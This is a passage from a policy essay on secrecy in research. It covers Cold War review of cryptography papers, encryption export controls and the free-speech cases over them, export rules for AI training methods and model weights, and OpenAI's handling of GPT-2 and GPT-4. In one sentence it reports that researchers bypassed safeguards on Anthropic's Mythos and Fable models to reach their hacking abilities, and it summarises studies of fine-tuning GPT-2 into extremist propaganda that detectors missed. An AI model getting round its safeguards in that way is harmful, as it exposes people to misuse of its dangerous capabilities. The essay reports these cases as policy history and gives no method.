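By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It thought two had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement with everyone involved. Wallerstein doesn't record whether the authors changed those papers or withdrew them.

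Two in 46 is about one in 23. Decades later, the Nature group flagged one biology paper in 2,600. The NSA's expert reviewers knew exactly what worried them, and the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other. Together they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein doubted that the system would work as well in larger fields, where officials knew less about the research.

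The review was a success by the researchers' standard, since it burdened them little and left them the final decision. The agency was less happy. Its officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage, and they disliked that copies of manuscripts were already circulating by the time journals received them. Two blockbusters, the papers on public-key cryptography and RSA, had appeared before the review existed.

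The system lasted about ten years. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The government came to rely more on controlling exports of encryption products, which led to the legal disputes of the 1990s.

The harm Inman had feared from publication was slow to arrive. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that few people outside governments wanted strong codes at first, so foreign countries encrypted less of their traffic than the agency had expected. Voluntary review did little to cause this delay, because the most important methods were already public.

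Inman also came to think he had worried about the wrong danger. After the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now ask how quickly researchers could get good codes into use. A 1981 study for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, had already warned that vulnerable civilian networks might threaten national security. Hellman had made much the same argument in 1977, but he later admitted that in deciding to publish, he had stopped asking what was right and had followed his ego.

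### Shamir's secrecy order and Merkle's leaked paper

Voluntary review didn't stop other parts of the government from using their own powers. In 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, were working on zero-knowledge proofs of identity, which let someone prove that they know a secret without revealing any of it. For example, a shop's machine can check a bank card that contains a secret by sending it one of two challenges, chosen at random. A real card can answer either challenge, but a forger can prepare a fake card for only one, so the fake passes each round half the time. After 20 rounds, each with fresh random numbers, the fake has less than one chance in a million of passing them all, and the shop has learned nothing that would help it copy the real card.

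The three researchers described their work to audiences in America, Europe and Israel that summer and applied for a US patent. In early 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army, according to *Moths to the Flame*. Shamir wrote to his colleagues telling them to destroy their copies of the paper. As with Davida's report, the government could no longer trace or recall what it was trying to keep secret.

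The government soon reversed the order. Landau (1988) writes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the NSA appears to have stepped in to help the researchers, though nobody would confirm it. The NSA had good reason to help, because its own review depended on the goodwill of people like Shamir. But researchers without influential friends would have had to rely on the formal appeal, and until at least 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

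The second failure involved Merkle, who had stood on the stage with Hellman in 1977. By 1989 he was working for Xerox and had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru for detecting changes to a file, all meant to run fast on ordinary computers. Xerox showed his paper to the government when it applied for a licence to export a program, and then didn't publish it. According to the news report *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, company officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it.

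Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them, worried that the NSA had restricted the paper, passed it to the programmer John Gilmore. In June, Gilmore had written about rumours of the new ciphers on an internet discussion group (*Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*, Gilmore, 1989), and he now released the paper itself. He argued that the ciphers could protect people's passwords and private mail, and that officials had no legal power to stop him.

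Gilmore had heard that Xerox feared losing business with the agency, which the company denied. Private requests leave so little evidence that the two sides could disagree about whether anyone had made one. Such a request also did not bind a reader who already had a copy.

The leak turned out to be useful to cryptographers. Within about two years, Shamir and Eli Biham had broken versions of both Merkle's Snefru and his Khafre, using a technique that IBM had discovered in 1974 and kept secret.

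### How long two secrets lasted

Differential cryptanalysis is one of two well-documented cases that show how long a result can stay secret. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the encrypted versions. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key. IBM's researchers found the technique while designing a cipher. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that they had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, because it could break many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced America's lead over other countries. The reasons were therefore partly security and partly competition between countries rather than companies.

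The British codebreaking agency GCHQ also kept public-key cryptography secret. James Ellis had the idea there in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found working methods. GCHQ didn't acknowledge the work until 1997.

| Secret result | Found in secret | Rediscovered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
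| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's way of agreeing on a key | GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | 16 years |

Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography because fewer outsiders were in a position to find it. Many people could see that computer users who had never met would need to exchange secrets, and solving that problem took a clever idea but no special equipment. Breaking a modern cipher took experience that hardly anyone outside governments had in the 1970s. Outsiders also got few clues from the cipher they studied most, because IBM had strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis.

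Secrecy hurt GCHQ's own work. Its mathematicians didn't see that their discovery, public-key encryption, could solve the problem of distributing keys, and they missed digital signatures entirely, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* on Schneier on Security. An army needs both less than a business that deals with strangers does. Researchers outside the government found the more valuable uses because they were trying to solve a different problem.

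These gaps may understate how long secrets usually last, because a secret that nobody has rediscovered or admitted to can't appear in the table. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government or its collaborators had examined every idea that public researchers had produced, usually some years earlier. He presumably also knew of ideas that public researchers hadn't reached.

A better way to train reasoning models is more like public-key cryptography than like IBM's attack. Many labs want one, have the skills and chips to look for it, and can quickly test whether an idea works. The field is also far larger than cryptography was in the 1970s, so such a method would probably stay secret for less than two years. A subtle way to make a model misbehave might stay secret longer, especially if only one lab thought to look for it.

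### Why people distrusted DES

The cipher that IBM had strengthened was the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. Banks and other businesses used it too. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, which also checked the design. The algorithm was public, but the reasons for its design were kept secret. Critics worried most about its S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data, because IBM wouldn't explain how it had chosen their numbers. They suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there so it could read other people's messages.

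The numbers in the S-boxes made DES stronger. When Biham and Shamir tried their attack, differential cryptanalysis, on DES, they found that it resisted far better than most other ciphers and that many changes to the S-boxes would have weakened it. The designers couldn't have explained their choices in the 1970s without revealing the attack.

But the critics were right about the key. The NSA had wanted to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and IBM and the agency compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes only 1/256 as long as trying every 64-bit key. In 1979 Inman said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. He later explained that the agency had wanted a code that would keep out business competitors but not a country determined to break it. By 1998 breaking it no longer took a country's resources, and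 a civil liberties group that Gilmore had helped found built a machine that cracked a DES key in less than three days.

The NSA had helped with one hidden choice that strengthened DES and pushed for another that weakened it, and outsiders could not tell which was which. A Senate committee investigated and published a four-page summary of its classified study in 1978. The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Someone who already distrusted the agency could easily read this as confirmation.

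Independent experts could have checked the S-boxes in confidence and told the public whether they contained a trap. But the NSF regarded the NSA as the only part of the government with competent cryptographers, and there were few outside the government. An AI lab that wants to keep the details of a safety measure secret has many more independent experts to choose from.

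## Export controls on encryption and the law on published algorithms

In the 1990s the US government worried less about cryptographers' papers than about the programs that implemented their ideas. It restricted the export of these programs under rules designed for weapons, although anyone could copy the programs in seconds.

### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption under its arms export regulations, which also cover missiles and tanks. Authors and companies asked the department whether a program counted as a munition, and if it did, they needed a licence to send it abroad. Officials consulted the NSA and approved products with short keys much more readily, so many American companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad.

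President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but exporters still needed licences. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the system in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could appeal within the department but not to a court.

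Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Other software was exempt from the controls if it was publicly available or came from fundamental research, but encryption software wasn't. Anyone could still export a printed book containing the same program.

### PGP on disk and on paper

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that brought public-key encryption to ordinary computer users. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

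Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book. Readers abroad could buy the book, scan it and have a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997, scanning thousands of pages. The government had foreseen the problem and, as the Ninth Circuit noted, reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that filled fewer than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. Snuffle could turn a hash function into a cipher, and Bernstein wrote it partly to show the distinction was absurd. He asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code, instructions in English, and a paper about the program. The department told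 him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

In August 1997 a trial judge barred the government from enforcing the rules against anyone who wanted to publish Bernstein's program, but suspended the order two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 the appeal court upheld the decision two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts hardly ever allow. The licensing system also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a court.

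The government argued that source code was different from other speech because it could control a computer. The majority replied that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it is useful. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that most people wanted encryption code to protect their messages and had no interest in reading it, so exporting it was more like shipping a machine. Both descriptions fit the code for training an AI model, since researchers read it to understand a method and companies run it to build a product.

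The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It didn't hold that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs directly. In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

The Sixth Circuit, another appeal court, reached a more durable decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing the programs. The judges held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection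 if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Because the rules had just changed, they sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the controls passed this test.

Under the new rules of January 2000, programmers could post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they told the government where to find it. Companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a one-time review. Bernstein went back to court in 2002 to argue that even these rules were a prior restraint, but the Supreme Court never settled the question.

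### What the encryption controls achieved

The controls gave the government time. The National Academies' 1996 study of cryptography policy concluded that they had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and much of the world's software came from American companies that needed licences to export strong encryption.

Export controls left foreign customers with weaker security. The usual export version had a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key, used by Netscape's web browser, in about eight days. The machine that cracked DES in 1998 could have tried all 1.1 trillion in seconds. Some companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to American customers too.

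Meanwhile, foreign companies made their own encryption products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries and found that at least 167 used strong algorithms. A foreign government or criminal group that wanted strong encryption could therefore get it without an American exporter. The count doesn't show how many people used these products, so the controls may still have affected less determined buyers.

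Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The keys had been weakened to keep foreigners' messages readable, but by then they also put Americans at risk.

Export controls on encryption worked best against products sold by large companies and worst against algorithms, which researchers had been publishing since the 1970s. AI training methods are much more like those algorithms than like the products.

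### The 1985 directive

The main American policy on openness in science dates from the Cold War. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but that open scientific communication contributed little to this. In September 1985 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It committed the government to leaving the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required an agency to control federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the agency had to classify it, preferably before awarding the money.

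The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it excludes proprietary research and product development. It also covers only federally funded work, so it doesn't protect most research at AI companies.

The second limit is that the ban on other restrictions applies "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." Those statutes include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out this loophole soon after Reagan signed the directive.

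### How the export rules treat a training paper

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods and technology, apply to AI companies whether or not they receive federal money, but they have two large exclusions. The first, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, is for unclassified information that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or conference organisers, as long as the sender intends it to become public if it is accepted.

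The second exclusion covers fundamental research results that the researchers intend to publish. It is in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. A company can use this exclusion but loses it once it decides to keep the results secret, as the bird flu teams did when they agreed to redactions. It regains the exclusion when it lifts the restriction on publishing them.

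Researchers still keep the exclusion if a review before publication delays the paper only briefly and only to protect patent rights, or if a sponsor checks only that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information. They also keep it if they voluntarily submit a paper to the US government for review and follow the outcome. AI labs could therefore take part in a voluntary review like the NSA's without making their papers harder to share afterwards.

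Whether research outside both exclusions needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The regulations have no separate category for methods of training language models, so a company can normally send such a method to a colleague in Germany without a licence. It may need a licence if the colleague is in Iran or works for Chinese military intelligence.

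Export controls treat an American AI lab's improved method for training reasoning models differently depending on how the lab shares it.

| What the lab does with the recipe | How the export rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Posts it on a public website | Exempt, even if the Chinese military downloads it |
| Emails a draft to a co-author in Beijing and intends to publish it | Exempt |
| Emails it to a colleague in Beijing and intends to keep it secret | An export to China, which may need a licence |
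| Keeps it secret but explains it to a Chinese employee in California | Also an export to China, which may need a licence |
| Keeps it secret until June, then publishes it | Covered until June, exempt afterwards |

The lab therefore faces more legal risk if it shares a training method privately with one person in Beijing than if it publishes the method for anyone to read. This makes sense if the rules are meant to stop companies from quietly selling valuable know-how while leaving science open, but little sense if they are meant to keep the method from a foreign government.

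### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Officials would normally refuse applications for most countries. Companies based in the US or 18 allied countries and territories could export to many destinations without a licence if they met security conditions.

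BIS chose weights because, it argued, a foreign government might obtain or reverse engineer a model's architecture and code but would still need the weights, or thousands of advanced chips to train its own model. The rule therefore also restricted chips, and let customers abroad use the models over the internet.

BIS exempted open weights. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models, partly because "proprietary algorithmic advances" let developers of closed models get more from the same computation. It also thought the benefits of open models, for example to safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks for the time being. To avoid pointless restrictions, it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one.

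BIS recognised that secret training methods helped keep American models ahead, but it put no new controls on those methods. As the methods improved, the threshold would have weakened. At Tadepalli's pooled estimate of 2.5-fold progress a year, developers could match a model that needed 10^26 operations with a tenth as many after about two and a half years, which would put the new model far below the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

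Companies never had to comply with the rule on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a formal repeal and said the rule would have stifled innovation. The repeal took about a year and a half. Gayed (2026) reported it on 2 December 2026 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

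### The position at the end of 2026

By then the administration had used export law against a single AI company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including employees in the US. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

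The department did this with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one this broad. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

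The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had advised companies for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

A similar letter about a secret training recipe might have a stronger legal basis. Mayer Brown notes that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and doubts whether a finished model fits that definition. A recipe for developing a model seems to fit it much better. The department could therefore try to stop a lab from sending a secret recipe to its office abroad, but under the current rules the lab could still publish it.

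The newest controls don't change this. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chips and Chinese companies' access to them through foreign data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No US export rule singles out methods of training language models. Some researchers, for example in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments may need controls on these methods.

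### Could the government stop a lab from publishing?

The argument for closing the gap is that export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology from adversaries, but a company can escape them by giving the technology to everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this objection to the 2025 rule, which left most open AI development uncontrolled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The same is true of a training method. Trade secret law can punish an employee who leaks one, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own.

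Critics of controls on open models reply that developers would have to check the identity of every user, which would defeat the purpose of openness. An article in Just Security argues that this would hold back American developers and do little about misuse abroad.

The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption for published information by changing its own regulations. It already makes two exceptions to it, for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready to load into a machine that makes guns. Complete training code that is ready to run on a large cluster of chips resembles the gun files, unlike a paper that explains the method in words and equations.

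The First Amendment would be the bigger obstacle, especially for papers. The judges in Bernstein's case had "no doubt" that courts would have to examine a law requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations. Protection for code is somewhat less certain because courts also consider what the code does. Weights are the hardest case because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

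National security can justify a prior restraint, but the standard is very high. The Ninth Circuit said the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and noted that the government hadn't tried to argue this about Snuffle. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

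A general training method would probably fail this test, because it does harm only indirectly, through the models people train with it. The government might do better under the more lenient test in Junger's case, but it would have to show that secrecy would help. That would be hard if other labs were likely to find the method within a year, or if a Chinese lab had already published it. The government would have a much stronger case for restricting a method that let small groups cheaply train a model to design weapons.

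A law requiring labs to get permission before publishing reasoning and training algorithms would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it named the covered methods precisely, set a short deadline for decisions and made the government justify each refusal in court. The Justice Department suggested much the same for cryptography papers in 1978. But even a careful law would not bind foreign labs publishing their own work abroad.

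The government can avoid much of the constitutional problem if a lab agrees to restrictions on publishing. Adleman accepted a delay of up to 60 days in publishing sensitive results in return for his 1980 grant, and an AI lab could accept a similar condition in a government contract. A lab without such a contract would still be free to publish.

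## GPT-2 and GPT-4: safety and competition as reasons to withhold

No law specified what AI labs should publish, so they made their own rules. In 2019, OpenAI described how it had built the language model GPT-2 but held back the full model for nine months. In 2023, it sold access to GPT-4 but published almost nothing about how it had built the model.

### What OpenAI released in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a Transformer trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. It had the same design as the company's first GPT but more than ten times as many weights. It could often continue a news story for several paragraphs, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate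 abuse, spam and phishing.

OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, the code for generating text and a paper on the method. It withheld the training code, the training data and the weights of three larger versions. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model from the paper, but it wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

OpenAI at first had no release schedule for GPT-2 and promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. It began calling its approach a "staged release" in May, MIT Technology Review noted.

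| Month in 2019 | Weights in the model released | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and a final report |

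OpenAI made each decision itself. It gave four universities access to the larger versions for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the standard agreement with these partners. They could not use the model commercially or pass it on, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

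### What the studies found

Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean ship, and showed the stories to 200 people per model. Readers rated the stories for believability, accuracy and clarity, which the researchers combined into a score out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model was not statistically significant.

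OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release the full model. But the larger increase came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in August, two months before the Cornell team finished this study. A staged release can make each step look harmless because the developer compares each model with the previous one.

Detecting machine-written text was harder than it first appeared. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, when guessing would have scored 50%. By November a better detector reached about 95%. If a website checked 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 written by people. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the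 time.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got propaganda that matched each ideology. An existing detector from Grover, a similar model, missed most of the fake texts. But it rarely flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one group would be good grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but no code and no large-scale misuse. Those people showed little technical skill, and OpenAI thought they had got the idea from press coverage of its announcement. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would probably have missed governments and sophisticated criminals.

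### How quickly others caught up

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before and that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. On most tests their model scored a little below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version.

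Shevlane interviewed AI researchers for his dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, and found that the whole project had used about $500,000 worth of computing. The students trained ten models, and the first was the best. One student thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

Google donated the computing power. According to the same student, it wanted researchers to publish work that used its chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. Grover's developers had published their training code but withheld their largest model. The students adapted that code, and it helped them produce the kind of model that both OpenAI and Grover's developers were withholding.

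Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had nearly released a replication of GPT-2 first. In June he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained how it could be misused, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing the model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then told him that GPT-2 itself probably wouldn't do much harm, but that labs would one day build more dangerous systems and the field needed a custom of letting people take their time. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

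The Brown students had emailed some of the OpenAI researchers behind GPT-2 for technical advice and got no reply. Nobody tried to stop them with a conversation like Leahy's, though it might not have worked. More than five groups had similar models. Any one of them could undo OpenAI's decision to withhold by publishing its own, and OpenAI had no reliable way to find out who they were.

### Pointless, publicity or a useful rehearsal?

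Critics called the delay futile because others could copy the model. Shevlane estimates that the delay kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months, and calls it "a partial success". Several companies also held back their own models. Hugging Face said it would release nothing larger until OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same even though it thought the danger was exaggerated.

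The delay probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals. Clark (2024), who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375*. He found that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later. The misuses had also done less damage so far than he expected. The people who might misuse a model were less capable than OpenAI had imagined, and many needed something as easy to use as ChatGPT.

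Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it, which fits Leahy's account that the secrecy made the project more attractive. The cost of copying it fell fast. By Clark's rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model of similar quality in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). A lab that delays a model like this can only hope to use the time well. OpenAI used it to study misuse and improve its detectors, but a few months was too little time to teach the public to distrust what it reads.

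Other critics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, and it did get a lot. Some researchers complained that journalists had been able to try the model before they could, and the announcement ended by advertising jobs. Researchers also tend to think that a lab calling its model dangerously capable is claiming credit for a breakthrough, but on one standard test GPT-2 beat the previous record by only 0.8 points.

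But the publicity theory doesn't explain what OpenAI withheld. Under the test for mixed motives, a company seeking an advantage would have kept the method from its rivals. OpenAI instead shared the method and withheld the finished model from people who couldn't train their own. It also stated its reasons, promised to revisit the decision in six months, and did so. A senior employee told Shevlane that staff had expected a hostile reaction.

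The same employee said the decision was partly symbolic. OpenAI wanted to change how the field published before the models became dangerous, and before Google released something similar without precautions. The release was a useful rehearsal. OpenAI produced a sharing agreement that other labs could adapt, and learned that it needed better contact with the groups replicating its work and that outside researchers resented having to wait. Grover's lead author argued that researchers needed the full model to build defences, and he gave his own largest model to those who asked for it by email.

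OpenAI's rehearsal with GPT-2 also had drawbacks. A false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning, and Clark concluded that OpenAI should have tested more of its fears before announcing them. For example, OpenAI had compared fake and real news articles, but had no experiment showing that GPT-2 could impersonate someone online. The rehearsal also involved withholding weights, not training methods. A lab can release a small model first and watch what people do with it, but there may be no harmless small version of an important training idea.

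### The reviews that followed

In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication, but didn't agree. According to Shevlane, one guest who had recently designed a large lab's review process left wanting to look into adding such a check.

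The Partnership then began drafting guidance. In September 2019 researchers at Salesforce consulted the Partnership's staff about a model slightly larger than GPT-2, and then released the model in full. The Partnership published its final recommendations, which were voluntary, in 2021. It asked labs to think about harmful consequences earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers.

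NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, went further and from 2020 required authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Its reviewers could also refer worrying papers to ethics reviewers. But a paper is often already online by the time a conference rejects it, so rejection denies the authors prestige without keeping the method from anyone. The requirement probably did more to make authors think about harm than to stop dangerous methods from spreading.

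Companies have more control over their employees' papers than conferences or universities do, and Shevlane thinks this is partly why companies were better at holding back models like GPT-2.

Staged release had mixed results elsewhere. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that researchers wouldn't fear losing it if they published unflattering results. Such a board would have improved on OpenAI's arrangement, in which OpenAI chose its own examiners and could block their papers.

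### What the GPT-4 report left out

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, rather than releasing them in stages as it had with GPT-2, and let customers use the model over the internet. But the GPT-3 paper gave the number of weights (175 billion), the main training settings, the mixture of data and the amount of computation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave none of these.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, 2023 |
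|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Architecture and training settings | Partly published | Published | Withheld |
| Training computation | Not given | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Described, with a sample | Sources and proportions described | Broad categories only |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Released in stages | Withheld | Withheld |

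The report explained these omissions by citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It confirmed only that GPT-4 was a Transformer, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using people's ratings. OpenAI described how it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. But its charts set GPT-4's computation to 1, so readers could see the trend but not the actual amount.

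Outsiders had to guess at GPT-4's architecture. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complained that almost everything needed to understand it was missing, and speculated that the model combined several specialised networks. The GPT-4 report was more open about how the model behaved, and included test scores, known weaknesses and a long account of the risks. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the report with influencing how later releases presented strengths and weaknesses together.

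A safety reason could explain some of the omissions much better than others.

| What OpenAI withheld | Safety reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong: users could remove the safeguards | Strong: customers pay for access |
| Architecture and training method | Moderate: other labs could catch up and race harder | Strong: other labs could catch up |
| Construction of the dataset | Weak: outsiders could use it to look for bias | Strong: it helps rivals and might invite copyright claims |
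| Training computation | Weak: the figure would help governments track progress | Moderate: it tells rivals how much to spend |
| Hardware | Very weak | Moderate: it reveals costs and suppliers |

Preventing misuse can explain only the first row well, since a fraudster can't use the name of a chip or the size of a training run. Fear of a race could justify withholding the details in every row, because any of them might help a rival a little. But a lab that worried mainly about a race would hesitate to advertise how capable its model was, and OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results and started selling access the same day. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview that week that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason than safety.

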